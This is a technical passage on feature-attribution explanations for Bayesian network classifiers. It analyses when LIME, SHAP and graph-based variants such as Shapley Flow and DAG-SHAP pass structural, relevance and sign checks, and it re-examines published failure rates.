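LIME in its usual form is not conditional, because it alters features without regard to how they depend on each other. As a result, a feature that the model does not use should have a coefficient of zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, in the version of LIME for tabular data, this coefficient is exactly zero in the limit of many samples. In practice it is zero only "up to noise from the sampling", as the paper found with a model that ignored its last six features.

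The noise arises because LIME fits a linear model to a limited number of random copies. The classifier's probabilities are not exactly linear, so the fit leaves an error on each copy. In a finite sample, a feature the classifier ignores will happen to be switched on slightly more or less often where the errors are positive, and the fit gives it a small coefficient as a result. With N equally weighted copies, each feature switched on half of the time and errors of typical size r, that coefficient is typically about 2r/√N. For r = 0.1, it is about 0.006 with 1,000 copies and still 0.0006 with 100,000.

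The tiny scores LIME gives to ignored features would be invisible on a bar chart, but converting scores into reasons keeps only the sign. An ignored feature becomes a positive or negative reason more or less at random, and its sign can change from one run of LIME to the next. With a threshold of zero, nearly every ignored feature ends up in the explanation and fails both the structural and the relevance check. Albini and colleagues added spurious features to trained classifiers and showed that LIME includes them in its explanations.

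A threshold slightly above the noise would remove most of these reasons. One way to choose the threshold is to add a few spurious features on purpose, as Albini and colleagues did, since those features' scores show how large the noise is. LIME's cap on the number of features can also filter out noise, but only if it is low enough. If the cap is ten and a class has four inputs, LIME may fill the remaining six places with noise.

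Too high a threshold would remove real reasons with small scores. Even without a threshold, LIME can miss a feature that the classifier uses. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, warns that the method can accidentally give a zero coefficient to a feature that is important to the prediction. None of the three checks would detect this omission.

### When SHAP is certain to pass

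If a Bayesian network classifier has one class and receives all its features, exact marginal SHAP always passes the structural check. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class value, and let i be a feature outside the Markov boundary of the class. The class probability depends only on the features in the boundary, so f gives the same result whatever value i has.
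2. Take any set S of known features that leaves out i. Marginal SHAP computes v(S) by filling in all the other features, including i, from background cases. To compute v(S ∪ {i}), it uses the same background cases but replaces their value of i with the actual one. By step 1, this changes none of the outputs, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S).
3. Every contribution of i is therefore zero, and so is its score. The conversion into reasons drops features that score zero, so each remaining reason runs from a feature in the boundary to the class. All these pairs are in the structural description.

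Steps 2 and 3 are the argument that marginal SHAP satisfies the Dummy axiom of Sundararajan and Najmi. Step 1 uses the Bayesian network to show that features outside the boundary are dummies. The result holds for any choice of background cases and any dependences between the features.

The result extends to several classes if no class is an input of another, since it applies to each class separately. It also covers the first class of any chain. In the "play outside" example, the chain predicts rain from temperature and pressure only, so exact marginal SHAP gives wind a score of zero for rain and never produces the reason (w, r) that Rago and colleagues object to.

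The guarantee does not cover the relevance and sign checks. A dummy never affects the output, but a feature that fails the relevance check may have no effect only in the case being explained. In the first classifier of the finance chain, for example, SHAP gives d a score of 0.04 for c = + when all features are +, so its explanation includes (d, c), which passes the structural check but fails the other two. With one class, averaging can therefore still produce irrelevant reasons, though none from outside the boundary.

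Albini and colleagues appear to contradict this result. They write that LIME and SHAP may in general satisfy the structural check only if the structural description links every feature to every class, as in naive Bayes. The infection network does not meet that condition, since crowded housing and absence from work are not inputs of infection, yet exact marginal SHAP would pass the check for every patient.

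The "only if" in their statement is too strong for exact marginal SHAP with a single class, but it holds for an attribution method that may give any feature a nonzero score. They are right that SHAP as a whole has no guarantee, because a guarantee would have to cover chains, conditional SHAP and approximate scores. Their counterexample for SHAP, the finance chain, has two classes.

A dummy is guaranteed a score of zero only if the scores are also computed exactly. Kernel SHAP, the widely used estimator from Lundberg and Lee's paper, estimates the scores with a weighted regression over sets of known features. With more than a few features, it can use only a sample of those sets, and the regression can then give a dummy a small nonzero score, much as LIME does. An estimator that adds features one at a time and records each change avoids this, because a dummy's change is zero in every order.

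A marginal SHAP chart for a single-class network can be used to test the software. If the chart shows a nonzero score for a feature outside the boundary, the cause is either estimation error or a program that fills in missing features conditionally.

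## How often LIME and SHAP fail in experiments

The finance chain proves that SHAP can fail the structural check, but a toy example cannot show how often this happens. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2022) introduced the three checks in *Descriptive accuracy in explanations* and used them to test LIME and SHAP on a range of trained classifiers. Their 2023 paper extends that work and gives failure rates for seven data sets.

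Shuttle has six features, and its label is the recommended control mode for landing a space shuttle. German covers credit risk, California covers house prices, and HELOC and LC (Lending Club) cover loans. Insurance and Child are Bayesian networks from a public repository, one about car insurance and the other about illness in newborn babies.

Albini and colleagues split continuous features into ranges and explained 100 cases per data set. For each explanation, they calculated the share of reasons that failed a check, then averaged these shares.

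| Data set | Classifier | Structural, SHAP | Structural, LIME | Relevance, SHAP | Relevance, LIME | Sign, SHAP | Sign, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.43% | 17.14% |
| German | naive Bayes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.56% | 49.55% |
| California | tree-augmented | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.75% | 16.75% |
| Insurance | chain of unrestricted networks | 67.07% | 89.26% | 0% | 59.56% | 78.77% | 93.07% |
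| Child | chain of unrestricted networks | 70.97% | 89.59% | 0% | 63.74% | 75.35% | 91.16% |
| HELOC | chain of decision trees | 100% | 100% | 51.77% | 62.21% | 94.42% | 97.87% |
| LC | chain of decision trees | 100% | 100% | 16.19% | 72.95% | 94.47% | 98.57% |

For both LIME and SHAP, the structural rates are exactly 0% on three data sets and 100% on two, which suggests that the rates depend more on the classifier's graph than on the attribution method. Albini and colleagues conclude instead that both methods systematically fail the structural check.

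### Results that the graph fixes in advance

Suppose a classifier has k features, m of which are inputs of the class to explain. If an explanation names every feature, a fraction (k − m)/k of them fail the structural check. An explanation that names features at random has the same failure rate on average.

In naive Bayes and tree-augmented classifiers, m equals k, so the rate is 0% whatever the scores are. Augmented networks with more arcs between features would also have had a rate of 0%, because the class is still a parent of every feature, as *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) describes.

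On HELOC and LC, m is almost certainly zero, meaning that the explained class takes only other classes as its inputs. Neither method identified a direct link in any of the 100 cases, and LIME gives nearly every feature a nonzero score, so it would have included a direct input if there had been one. With this design, a random list of features would also score 100%.

In 2020, however, Rago and colleagues tested a chain called Emotions, with 72 features and six classes, in which only 1.1% of the links run from one class to another. This share matches a structure in which every feature links directly to every class (432 links) and five more links join the classes. Any flat explanation of that classifier would pass the structural check.

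So the structural rate could vary with the attribution method only on Insurance and Child. On the other five data sets, it would be the same for any method, so it provides no evidence about LIME or SHAP.

### The Child network

The 2020 paper also used the Child network, and its figures help explain the rates for that network. The classifier has seven features and 13 classes, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 possible reasons from a feature to a class. Of the network's 25 arcs, 16 (64%) run between classes, and the other nine run directly from a feature to a class.

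An explanation that named all 91 pairs would fail on 82 of them, or 90.1%. The experiment does not include this baseline, and LIME's failure rate of 89.59% is only slightly lower.

In the 2020 experiment, SHAP gave a nonzero score to 31 of the pairs (34.1%). If those include all nine direct links, the other 22 fail, which is a rate of 70.97%, exactly as in the 2023 table. LIME gave a nonzero score to about 87 pairs (95.3%). Subtracting the same nine gives a failure rate of 89.6%, which also matches the 2023 table. The 2023 experiment therefore seems to have used much the same setup for this network.

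If so, both methods find all nine direct links, and LIME's rate is higher (90% versus 71%) only because it lists more reasons (87 versus 31).

The same arithmetic gives rough failure rates for Asia, a small teaching network about lung disease that appears only in the 2020 paper. It has two features and six classes, and three of the 12 possible pairs are direct links. LIME's output included all 12 pairs, so 75% of them would fail the structural check. SHAP's included nine on average, among them the three direct links, so about two-thirds would fail.

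### Indirect reasons and idle ones

A structural failure can be either a real influence that runs through another class, like (n, e) in the finance chain, or an idle reason, meaning one that fails the relevance check. The two rates together show how many failures are of each kind.

On Insurance and Child, none of SHAP's reasons is idle, so all its structural failures there are features that affect the class only indirectly. All of LIME's idle reasons on these two classifiers must be among its structural failures, because Albini and colleagues found no idle direct links when they applied LIME along the classifiers' links. On HELOC and LC, there are no direct reasons to consider.

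| Data set | Method | Direct | Indirect but relevant | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | SHAP | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Insurance | LIME | 11% | 30% | 60% |
| Child | SHAP | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Child | LIME | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| HELOC | SHAP | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| HELOC | LIME | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| LC | SHAP | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| LC | LIME | 0% | 27% | 73% |

Deleting LIME's idle reasons would lower its structural failure rate to about 73% on Insurance and 71% on Child, close to SHAP's 67% and 71%. The remaining failures come from the flat format. On Child, about 31 of the 91 pairs are relevant and only nine are direct, so a flat explanation that listed every relevant feature and no others would still fail the structural check about 71% of the time. SHAP already fails at that rate and could lower it only by leaving out features that affect the prediction.

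Whether SHAP's 71% is a serious fault therefore depends on how one judges indirect reasons. Someone who accepts (n, e) as a reason would find no fault with SHAP on Insurance or Child. LIME's idle reasons are harder to defend than SHAP's indirect ones.

SHAP's 0% failure rate for relevance on these two networks is consistent with the result that exact marginal SHAP assigns zero attribution to features that never affect the output. The rate is still a little surprising, because averaging over other cases produced the idle reason (d, e) in the finance chain. In these networks, a feature that mattered to a class in other cases evidently mattered in the sampled case too. This may not hold for other classifiers, and Albini and colleagues show in an appendix that the approximate implementations of SHAP that people use in practice can fail the relevance check.

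SHAP does produce idle reasons for the chains of decision trees. A tree splits its inputs into regions and gives the same output throughout each region, so changing one feature often has no effect on the case at hand, even if the feature matters elsewhere. Just over half of SHAP's reasons are idle on HELOC, compared with about one in six on LC, where most of its reasons are real influences. The structural check doesn't show this difference because its result is 100% for both data sets.

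### Sign failures that no method could avoid

On Shuttle, German and California, no method fails any check except the sign check. But many of the sign check failures come from features for which neither sign is correct.

In the 2020 experiments, an average of 83.6% of the links in the naive Bayes classifier for Shuttle had a valid sign. An explanation that names every feature must therefore fail on at least 16.4% of its reasons, and in 2023 SHAP failed on 16.43%. For German, only 51.6% of the links had a valid sign, so the minimum is 48.4%. LIME failed on 49.55%. The 2020 German classifier split age into ten ranges, and features with that many values rarely have a valid sign.

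LIME and SHAP could lower these rates by omitting the features in question, but hardly by choosing better signs. (SHAP's 54.56% on German leaves some room for improvement.)

The sign rates also depend heavily on how violations are counted. In 2020, Rago and colleagues tested a similarly worded property on a sample of 25,000 reasons per data set. For the Child network, they found violations in 2.5% of LIME's reasons and 5.6% of SHAP's. The 2023 rates for the same network are 91% and 75%. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, so the two experiments must have measured different things, and neither pair of rates is strong evidence without the details of the calculation.

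### The cut-off, the cases and the omissions

LIME's rates would probably be very different with a cut-off above zero. The 2020 experiments used the default of 5,000 altered copies, so with fit errors of about 0.1, sampling noise would be around 0.003. A cut-off of 0.01 might remove most of the idle reasons on Insurance and Child and bring LIME's structural rates close to SHAP's. It would not change the structural rates on HELOC and LC, which would stay at 100% as long as an explanation named any feature.

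Rago and colleagues drew their test cases for the Child network from 1,080 artificial cases, which they generated from combinations of feature values. A combination that almost never occurs in a real baby therefore counts as much as a common one. If the 2023 experiment did the same, its rates describe the classifier's possible inputs rather than the patients a hospital would see. This hardly affects the structural rates, since the same links apply to every case, but it could raise or lower the relevance and sign rates.

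A method with a low failure rate can also omit features that affect the prediction. In the 2020 paper's voting data, every feature of the naive Bayes classifier affected the predicted probability in every test case, but SHAP gave a nonzero score to only about 80% of them. It did worst with negative reasons, reporting them for only 7.3% of the links when 22.9% opposed the prediction. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, SHAP scored only 55% of the links. LIME scored all of them on both data sets. By failure rate alone, SHAP is more accurate than LIME on Insurance and Child, but part of its advantage on other data may come from scoring fewer links.

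The 2020, 2022 and 2023 papers have the same four authors, so their figures do not independently confirm one another. The close match on Child shows that the group's results are reproducible within its own setup. Repeating the test on other known networks, where some features have an edge into the explained class and others do not, would be more informative, with the rate for naming every feature reported alongside the results.

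## Attributions computed along the graph

A flat explanation that lists exactly the relevant features can still fail the structural check, because some of those features may affect the class only through other classes. One remedy is to attach the numerical scores to the classifier's links, so that an explanation can include a link from one class to another. Albini and colleagues built variants of SHAP and LIME that do this. Several other methods also compute scores along a graph, but their graph usually describes how the features influence each other in the world, while a structural description lists the classifier's steps. Whether a method can pass the structural check depends mostly on which graph it uses.

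### SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME

Albini and colleagues call their variants SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME, after structural descriptive accuracy. Each applies the ordinary attribution method to one class at a time, using only that class's inputs:

1. Find the classes whose inputs are all features. There is always at least one.
2. Run SHAP or LIME on the classifier for each of these classes, and attach each score to the link from the input to the class.
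3. Mark these classes as covered, and treat their predicted values as known inputs from then on.
4. Repeat with the classes whose inputs are now all features or covered classes, until every class is covered.

In the finance chain, the first round scores the inputs of c and the second scores the inputs of e. Both c = + and e = + start with a probability of 0.60. The table shows SDA-SHAP's scores and how the probability of the second variable's predicted value changes when only the first variable switches to −.

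| Link | Score | Probability after the change | Relevance | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | 0.04 | 0.60 | fail | fail |
| h → c | −0.19 | 1 | pass | pass |
| n → c | 0.18 | 0.35 | pass | pass |
| s → e | −0.19 | 1 | pass | pass |
| c → e | 0.31 | 0 | pass | pass |

All five links are in the structural description, so the explanation passes the structural check. The link from d to c has no effect for this input, but it again gets a positive score from averaging over other inputs.

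SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME always pass the structural check because they only score pairs in the structural description. Random scores on the same five links would also pass. The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP no longer affects the result of this check, because the calculation excludes variables that are not inputs of the class.

The scores on the first three links divide up a change in the probability of c = +, while those on the last two divide up a change in the probability of e = +. The user therefore cannot use the score of −0.19 for h to judge how much h affects e.

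Scoring a class as an input also requires deciding how common its values are. The published scores for e follow from the Shapley formula if c = + and c = − are equally likely. But the first classifier predicts c = + for five of the eight combinations of d, h and n. With those frequencies, the score of c falls from 0.31 to 0.23, which equals the sum of the ordinary SHAP scores of d, h and n for e. The signs stay the same here, so the choice does not affect any of the checks.

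Handling one class at a time can also save computation. Exact Shapley values for 30 features require the expected prediction for more than a billion sets of known features. If a chain has ten classes with five inputs each, SDA-SHAP needs 320 such sets.

### The failures that remain

Albini and colleagues tested both variants in the same experiment as ordinary SHAP and LIME. On Shuttle, German and California, every feature is already an input of the class, so the variants are the same as the originals. On the four chains, the following shares of reasons failed:

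| Data set | Relevance, SDA-SHAP | Relevance, SDA-LIME | Sign, SDA-SHAP | Sign, SDA-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0% | 0% | 41.77% | 42.56% |
| Child | 0% | 0% | 21.18% | 21.18% |
| HELOC | 25.60% | 31.21% | 77.88% | 82.09% |
| LC | 0% | 0% | 52.26% | 57.63% |

LIME benefits most from the variant because most of its idle reasons came from sampling noise in the scores of unused features. When LIME explains a class, the variant leaves out the features that class does not use, and the relevance failures disappear on three of the four data sets.

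Sign failures also fall. For SHAP, they drop from 75% to 21% on Child and from 94% to 78% on HELOC. This does not mean that SHAP now assigns better signs to the same pairs, because the figures compare different sets of reasons. The flat explanations pair features with classes, while the variants score the classifier's links, many of which run between classes.

On Child, the two variants have identical rates. The most likely reason is that both list nearly every link with the same signs, and that the failures are links for which neither sign is correct, so no choice of scores could fix them.

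Decision trees make such links common, because changing a feature to another value on the same side of a split does not affect the probability. The link then fails under either sign, even if a change across the split would have a large effect. This could explain why about half of the links on LC fail the sign check although none fails the relevance check.

### Causal graphs of the features

Other methods start from a causal graph of the features. A simplified version of the infection example illustrates them. Its only features are crowded housing and exposure, which have the same probabilities as B and A in the earlier conditional SHAP example. Here housing causes exposure, and exposure causes infection.

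The classifier receives both features but uses only exposure, so its structural description is {(exposure, infection)}. For an exposed patient in crowded housing, it gives infection a probability of 0.90. The probability would be 0.82 if only the housing were known, and 0.50 if neither feature were known. The marginal and conditional scores are therefore the same as before.

| Method | Exposure | Crowded housing | Structural check |
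|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.40 | 0 | pass |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.24 | 0.16 | fail |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.08 | 0.32 | fail |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.24 | 0.16 | fail |

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduces a version of SHAP in which the user chooses how much weight to give each order of revealing the features. The user can, for example, allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. This restriction assigns an indirect effect to the most distant cause. Housing always comes first, so it receives the whole increase from 0.50 to 0.82, and exposure receives only the remaining 0.08.

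The method drops the Shapley rule's symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for interchangeable features, but keeps the other three axioms. Putting effects first would give exposure the full 0.40 in this example, but this would not work in general. A feature such as absence from work, which is an effect of fever, would then receive credit that should go to fever, the feature the classifier actually uses.

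*Asymmetric Shapley values* states that its graph describes the causal structure of the data. It distinguishes this from treating the prediction process itself as causal, in which case ordinary Shapley values are enough. Janzing and colleagues treat the prediction process as causal when they defend marginal SHAP, which is the view that suits the structural check.

Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but set the known features by intervention. *Causal Shapley Values* also divides each contribution into a direct effect, from the feature's own value in the model, and an indirect effect, from the change the intervention causes in features not yet set. Housing's score of 0.16 is entirely indirect, and exposure's 0.24 is entirely direct. Keeping only the direct parts would remove housing and let the explanation pass. The same holds for any classifier with a single class, because a feature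 the model doesn't use has no direct effect on it.

The *shapr* package computes both kinds of score. Users supply a full or partial causal order of the features and group features that share a position in that order. For causal Shapley values, they must also state whether the dependence within each group is due to confounding, meaning a common cause outside the group.

The option to declare features confounded matters for naive Bayes, where the class is the common cause of all the features. If the user puts all the features in one confounded group, setting one of them leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so causal Shapley values equal marginal SHAP scores. The user could not get a causal order of the features from the network's arcs, because naive Bayes has no arcs between features.

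### Shapley Flow

A single score for each feature has to combine its direct and indirect effects. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) instead gives credit to the edges of a causal graph. Its example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. The model depends directly only on the sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit, and causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the variables it affects.

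Shapley Flow compares the case to explain with a background case. At first, every edge carries the background value of the variable at its tail. The algorithm then switches the edges to the actual values one route at a time:

1. Start at a variable with no incoming edges and follow one of its outgoing edges, passing on the variable's actual value.
2. Recalculate the variable at the end of that edge, then continue along one of its own outgoing edges until the route reaches the model's output.
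3. Credit the change in the output to every edge on the route.
4. Go back to the last variable with an unused outgoing edge and follow that edge, until no edges are left.
5. Repeat with every possible order of edges and average the credits.

Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only method that satisfies four axioms. The axioms refer to cuts, which divide the graph into an upstream part containing the sources and a downstream part containing the output.

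- **Efficiency:** the scores of the edges that cross any cut add up to the actual prediction minus the background prediction.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- **Dummy:** an edge that never changes the output scores zero.
- **Boundary consistency:** an edge has the same score whichever cut one considers.

Efficiency and boundary consistency imply that the credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out of it. The housing example shows this if we average over all background cases. Housing does not fully determine exposure, so the graph also needs a noise variable for everything else that affects exposure. Under Wang and colleagues' treatment of noise for discrete variables, the edge to exposure from housing scores 0.34 and the edge from noise scores 0.06. The edge from exposure to the classifier scores 0.40, which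 is their sum. The edge from housing to the classifier scores zero.

Whether this output passes the structural check depends on which scores one turns into reasons. The edges into the classifier give only the reason (exposure, infection), which passes. The dummy axiom guarantees this result for any classifier with one class. Converting every edge into a reason would also produce (housing, exposure), which fails because the classifier takes exposure as given and never evaluates it. Wang and colleagues suggest summing the scores on each feature's outgoing edges to get feature scores. This gives housing a score of 0.34 and produces the reason (housing, infection), which also fails.

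Wang and colleagues tested the method with linear models, for which the true direct and indirect effects are known. One data set contained 18 measurements of 9,932 people from a national health survey. Averaged over 1,000 test cases, the errors were as follows:

| Method | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.6 |
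| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shapley Flow is the only method with no errors in either column. But a reason for a single-class prediction concerns only the direct effect, which marginal SHAP gets exactly right without a causal graph. Shapley Flow's result for indirect effects also depends on the graph being correct. Wang and colleagues say that they based their graph on a limited understanding of the variables and that it is an oversimplification.

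Conditional SHAP gave age the wrong sign in one case with a nonlinear model of survival. The person was 40 and the background case was 35. Marginal SHAP gave age a score of 0.10 towards earlier death, while conditional SHAP gave it −0.26, as if being older were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone over 40, so when the true age was revealed after the magnesium level, the expected age fell and so did the predicted risk.

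### Recursive Shapley values

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) also scores edges, but works down from the sources one variable at a time. The method first uses the Shapley formula to divide the total change in the output among the source variables. At each variable, it then divides that variable's credit among its outgoing edges, based on how much credit the variable would have received if only some of those edges had passed on its change.

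Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, illustrate the advantage with a variable X₁, a copy X₂ = X₁ and an output Y = X₁X₂. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. The standard direct and indirect effects are computed by sending the change along one route, either straight to Y or through X₂, while holding the other at its old value. Both effects are therefore zero, although the total effect is 1. The recursive method averages over whether the other route is active and attributes 1/2 to each route.

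Like Shapley Flow, the method conserves credit at each variable and gives redundant edges no credit. Unlike Shapley Flow, it averages over the noise in the equations and attributes the whole expected change to the sources. In the housing example, learning that the housing is crowded raises the expected probability of infection from 0.50 to 0.82. The edge from housing to exposure and the edge from exposure to the classifier each receive 0.32 in credit. The remaining 0.08 is unexplained because it comes from this patient's actual exposure.

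The edges into the classifier again give only (exposure, infection), so they pass the structural check. Converting the edge between the two features would add the same reason that fails the check in Shapley Flow.

### DAG-SHAP

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced DAG-SHAP, which intervenes on individual edges. An edge intervention fixes the value that one variable passes to another and leaves the first variable's other outgoing edges unchanged. DAG-SHAP averages each edge's contribution over all orders in which each variable's incoming edges come before its outgoing edges. A feature's score is the sum of the scores on its outgoing edges.

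They want feature scores to have four properties:

- **Causality:** scores reflect the effects of interventions, not correlations.
- **Efficiency:** the scores of all features add up to the prediction minus the expected prediction.
- **Externality:** a feature can gain credit from acting together with features that it influences.
- **Exogeneity:** a feature gets credit only for the part of its influence that did not come from other features.

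Among the eight methods they compare, only DAG-SHAP has all four properties. By their account, marginal SHAP lacks only causality, and asymmetric Shapley values lack only externality.

Exogeneity conflicts with the structural check. In the housing example, DAG-SHAP gives 0.32 to the edge from housing to exposure and 0.08 to the edge from exposure to the classifier. Its feature scores are therefore the same as the asymmetric ones, and the reason (housing, infection) fails the check. If exposure were an exact copy of housing, DAG-SHAP would give exposure no credit. The explanation would then contain only the reason (housing, infection), even though the classifier ignores housing. Keeping only the edges into the classifier would pass the check, but if exposure were an exact copy, the explanation would be empty.

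#### The criticism of Shapley Flow

In the Shapley Flow paper, Wang and colleagues attach a separate noise variable to every variable except the output, and each noise variable counts as a source. A variable with incoming edges can therefore make its own contribution. In the housing example, exposure's own contribution is the 0.06 on the edge from its noise. Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow lets only variables without incoming edges make their own contributions, while all others just pass on credit. Their objection applies instead to recursive Shapley values, which average over the noise.

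Sun and colleagues also object that Shapley Flow's feature scores do not add up to the change in the prediction. This is true if each feature's score is the sum of its outgoing edges. Housing then scores 0.34 and exposure 0.40, which makes 0.74, although the prediction changes by only 0.40. The total is too high because credit that passes through both features is counted twice. The scores of the edges crossing any single cut do add up to the change, as the efficiency axiom requires.

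DAG-SHAP and Shapley Flow can agree on how much a feature contributes on its own. Sun and colleagues use an example in which X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report DAG-SHAP scores of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, and conclude that DAG-SHAP correctly ranks X₁ higher.

These scores combine a starting output of zero with later outputs that average over the noise. The output always equals X₂, whose average is 1. If the starting output is that average and the other expectations are recalculated, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1/2. If X₁ and the noise both start at zero and those values are kept throughout, it gives each feature 1. Under either baseline, Shapley Flow gives X₁ and the noise in X₂ the same credit that DAG-SHAP gives the two features.

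#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared five methods on one synthetic data set and two real ones, on census incomes and young men's wages. The synthetic target was Y = X₁X₃ + X₂X₄, where X₃ and X₄ were each the sum of X₁, X₂ and its own noise term. The table gives each method's mean absolute error relative to a benchmark.

| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal | Asymmetric |
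|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, boosted trees | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Census, boosted trees | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Wages, neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Wages, boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

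DAG-SHAP has the smallest error in every row, but the benchmark favours it. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting each feature with several outgoing edges into copies with one edge each, computing asymmetric causal Shapley values on the new graph, and adding up the copies' scores. Scoring these copies is nearly the same as scoring the edges, which is what DAG-SHAP does. Much of DAG-SHAP's error may be sampling noise, since each explanation used only 200 random orders.

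The experiments therefore show that the other methods define credit differently, which was already clear from their formulas. They do not test which method best describes the model. Sun and colleagues also left out the two closest competitors, Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, on the grounds that every feature in their data makes its own contribution. That reason does not apply to Shapley Flow because of the noise variables.

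### Using the classifier's own graph

A user can give Shapley Flow or DAG-SHAP a graph of the classifier instead of a graph of the world. Wang and colleagues note that Shapley Flow can explain whole machine-learning pipelines, in which some variables are outputs of models. In the finance chain, c would be such a variable. The table compares the two methods with SDA-SHAP. The two new columns use all sixteen inputs as equally likely background cases.

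| Link | SDA-SHAP | Shapley Flow | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| h → c | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| n → c | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| s → e | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| c → e | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0 |

All three explanations pass the structural check, since every link in the table is in the structural description. Recursive Shapley values would give the same scores as Shapley Flow, because each variable here has only one outgoing link.

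The Shapley Flow scores for the four features are their ordinary SHAP scores for e, attached to the links through which the features act. The three scores flowing into c add up to the 0.23 flowing out of it. Shapley Flow measures what each link contributes to the final prediction, whereas SDA-SHAP measures what it contributes to the next variable. Albini and colleagues describe this as the difference between a global flow and the importance of local influences. The housing market h strongly affects c but has little effect on e on average, so its score is −0.19 under SDA-SHAP and −0.05 under Shapley Flow.

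The local measure fits the definition of a reason better, because the pair (h, c) is a claim about how h affects c, and the sign check tests that claim against the probability of c. A flow score instead has the sign of the effect on e. If c opposed the prediction for e, a feature that supported c would usually have a negative flow, and the reason would have the wrong sign. The global measure is more useful for tracing where the final prediction came from. Shapley Flow also requires a graph with a single output, so a user who wanted explanations of both c and e would have to run it twice.

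DAG-SHAP gives the link from c to e no credit because the features determine c. Once the actual values of d, h and n have reached the first classifier, c is already + and passing it on changes nothing. The explanation passes the structural check but omits the link through which those three features reach e. In any chain that passes on predicted values, every link that leaves a class will likewise get no credit.

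None of the three methods removes the idle reason (d, c), because all of them still average over other cases.

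## Explanations selected from the classifier's own links

One way to remove idle reasons such as (d, c) is to drop scores and instead test each link in the structural description, showing only the links that pass. The resulting explanation always passes the structural check, whatever the test is. Between 2020 and 2023, Albini, Rago, Baroni and Toni developed three methods of this kind, which differ mainly in the test they use.

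### Critical and potential influences

In their 2020 paper on counterfactual explanations, Albini and colleagues wanted to show what would have made the classifier predict something else. They keep two kinds of link. A link from V to W is a critical influence if any change to V alone would change the predicted value of W. A link that is not critical is a potential influence if, under some other setting of W's other inputs, V's actual value would lead to the actual prediction for W and another value of V would lead to a different one.

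In the all-+ case of the finance chain, n → c and c → e are critical. The link d → c is a potential influence, because if h and n were both −, changing d from + to − would change the prediction for c from + to −. The explanation leaves out h and s, the two reasons against the prediction, because there is no setting in which changing h from + to − would change c from + to −, and the same is true of s and e. The method passes the structural check but fails the relevance check, because it omits both reasons against the prediction and includes d, which makes no difference in this case.

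Potential influences are more useful for planning several changes at once. In the university admissions example, the classifier rejects an applicant who has no work experience, has applied before, failed the entrance exam and has low grades. No single change would reverse the decision, so all four links are potential influences. If the applicant had work experience, the classifier would still reject them, but the link from grades would become critical. Work experience and good grades together would therefore have been enough for admission.

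Albini and colleagues tested this strategy by changing one feature at a time until the prediction changed. They chose a critical influence if there was one and a potential influence otherwise. For the voting records, this took 4.7 changes on average, compared with 9.5 when they chose features at random. For a data set on parole violations, the averages were 2.1 and 3.0.

An explanation that showed only critical influences would often be empty, because 375 of the 435 voting cases and 547 of the 675 parole cases had none. When they do occur, they can be revealing. For one woman on parole, the links from her sex and from her race were both critical, so changing either entry alone would have changed the prediction from "non-violator" to "violator".

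Finding critical influences takes little computation, but finding potential ones can require checking every combination of the inputs' values. Ten inputs with nine values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. In their later experiments, Rago and colleagues could not compute explanations based on potential influences for the German credit data or COMPAS.

### Influence-driven explanations

Rago and colleagues turned the method into a general recipe, which they call influence-driven explanations:

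1. Choose the links to consider. For chains, these are the network's reversed arcs.
2. Choose the labels that a link can receive, such as "support" and "attack", and a yes-or-no condition for each label.
3. Keep the links that meet a condition for the case at hand.
4. Drop any variable that has no path of kept links to the class being explained.

The 2021 version by Rago and colleagues keeps as many variables as these rules allow, so each case has exactly one explanation for a given class.

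The recipe also covers LIME and SHAP if one considers every feature-class pair and uses the sign of the score as the condition. The guarantee for the structural check then no longer holds, because it comes from the choice of links in step 1.

The monotonic version of the recipe uses the sign check as its condition, counting supports as positive reasons and attacks as negative ones. The averaged version uses the weaker condition, which compares the actual probability with a weighted average over the alternative values.

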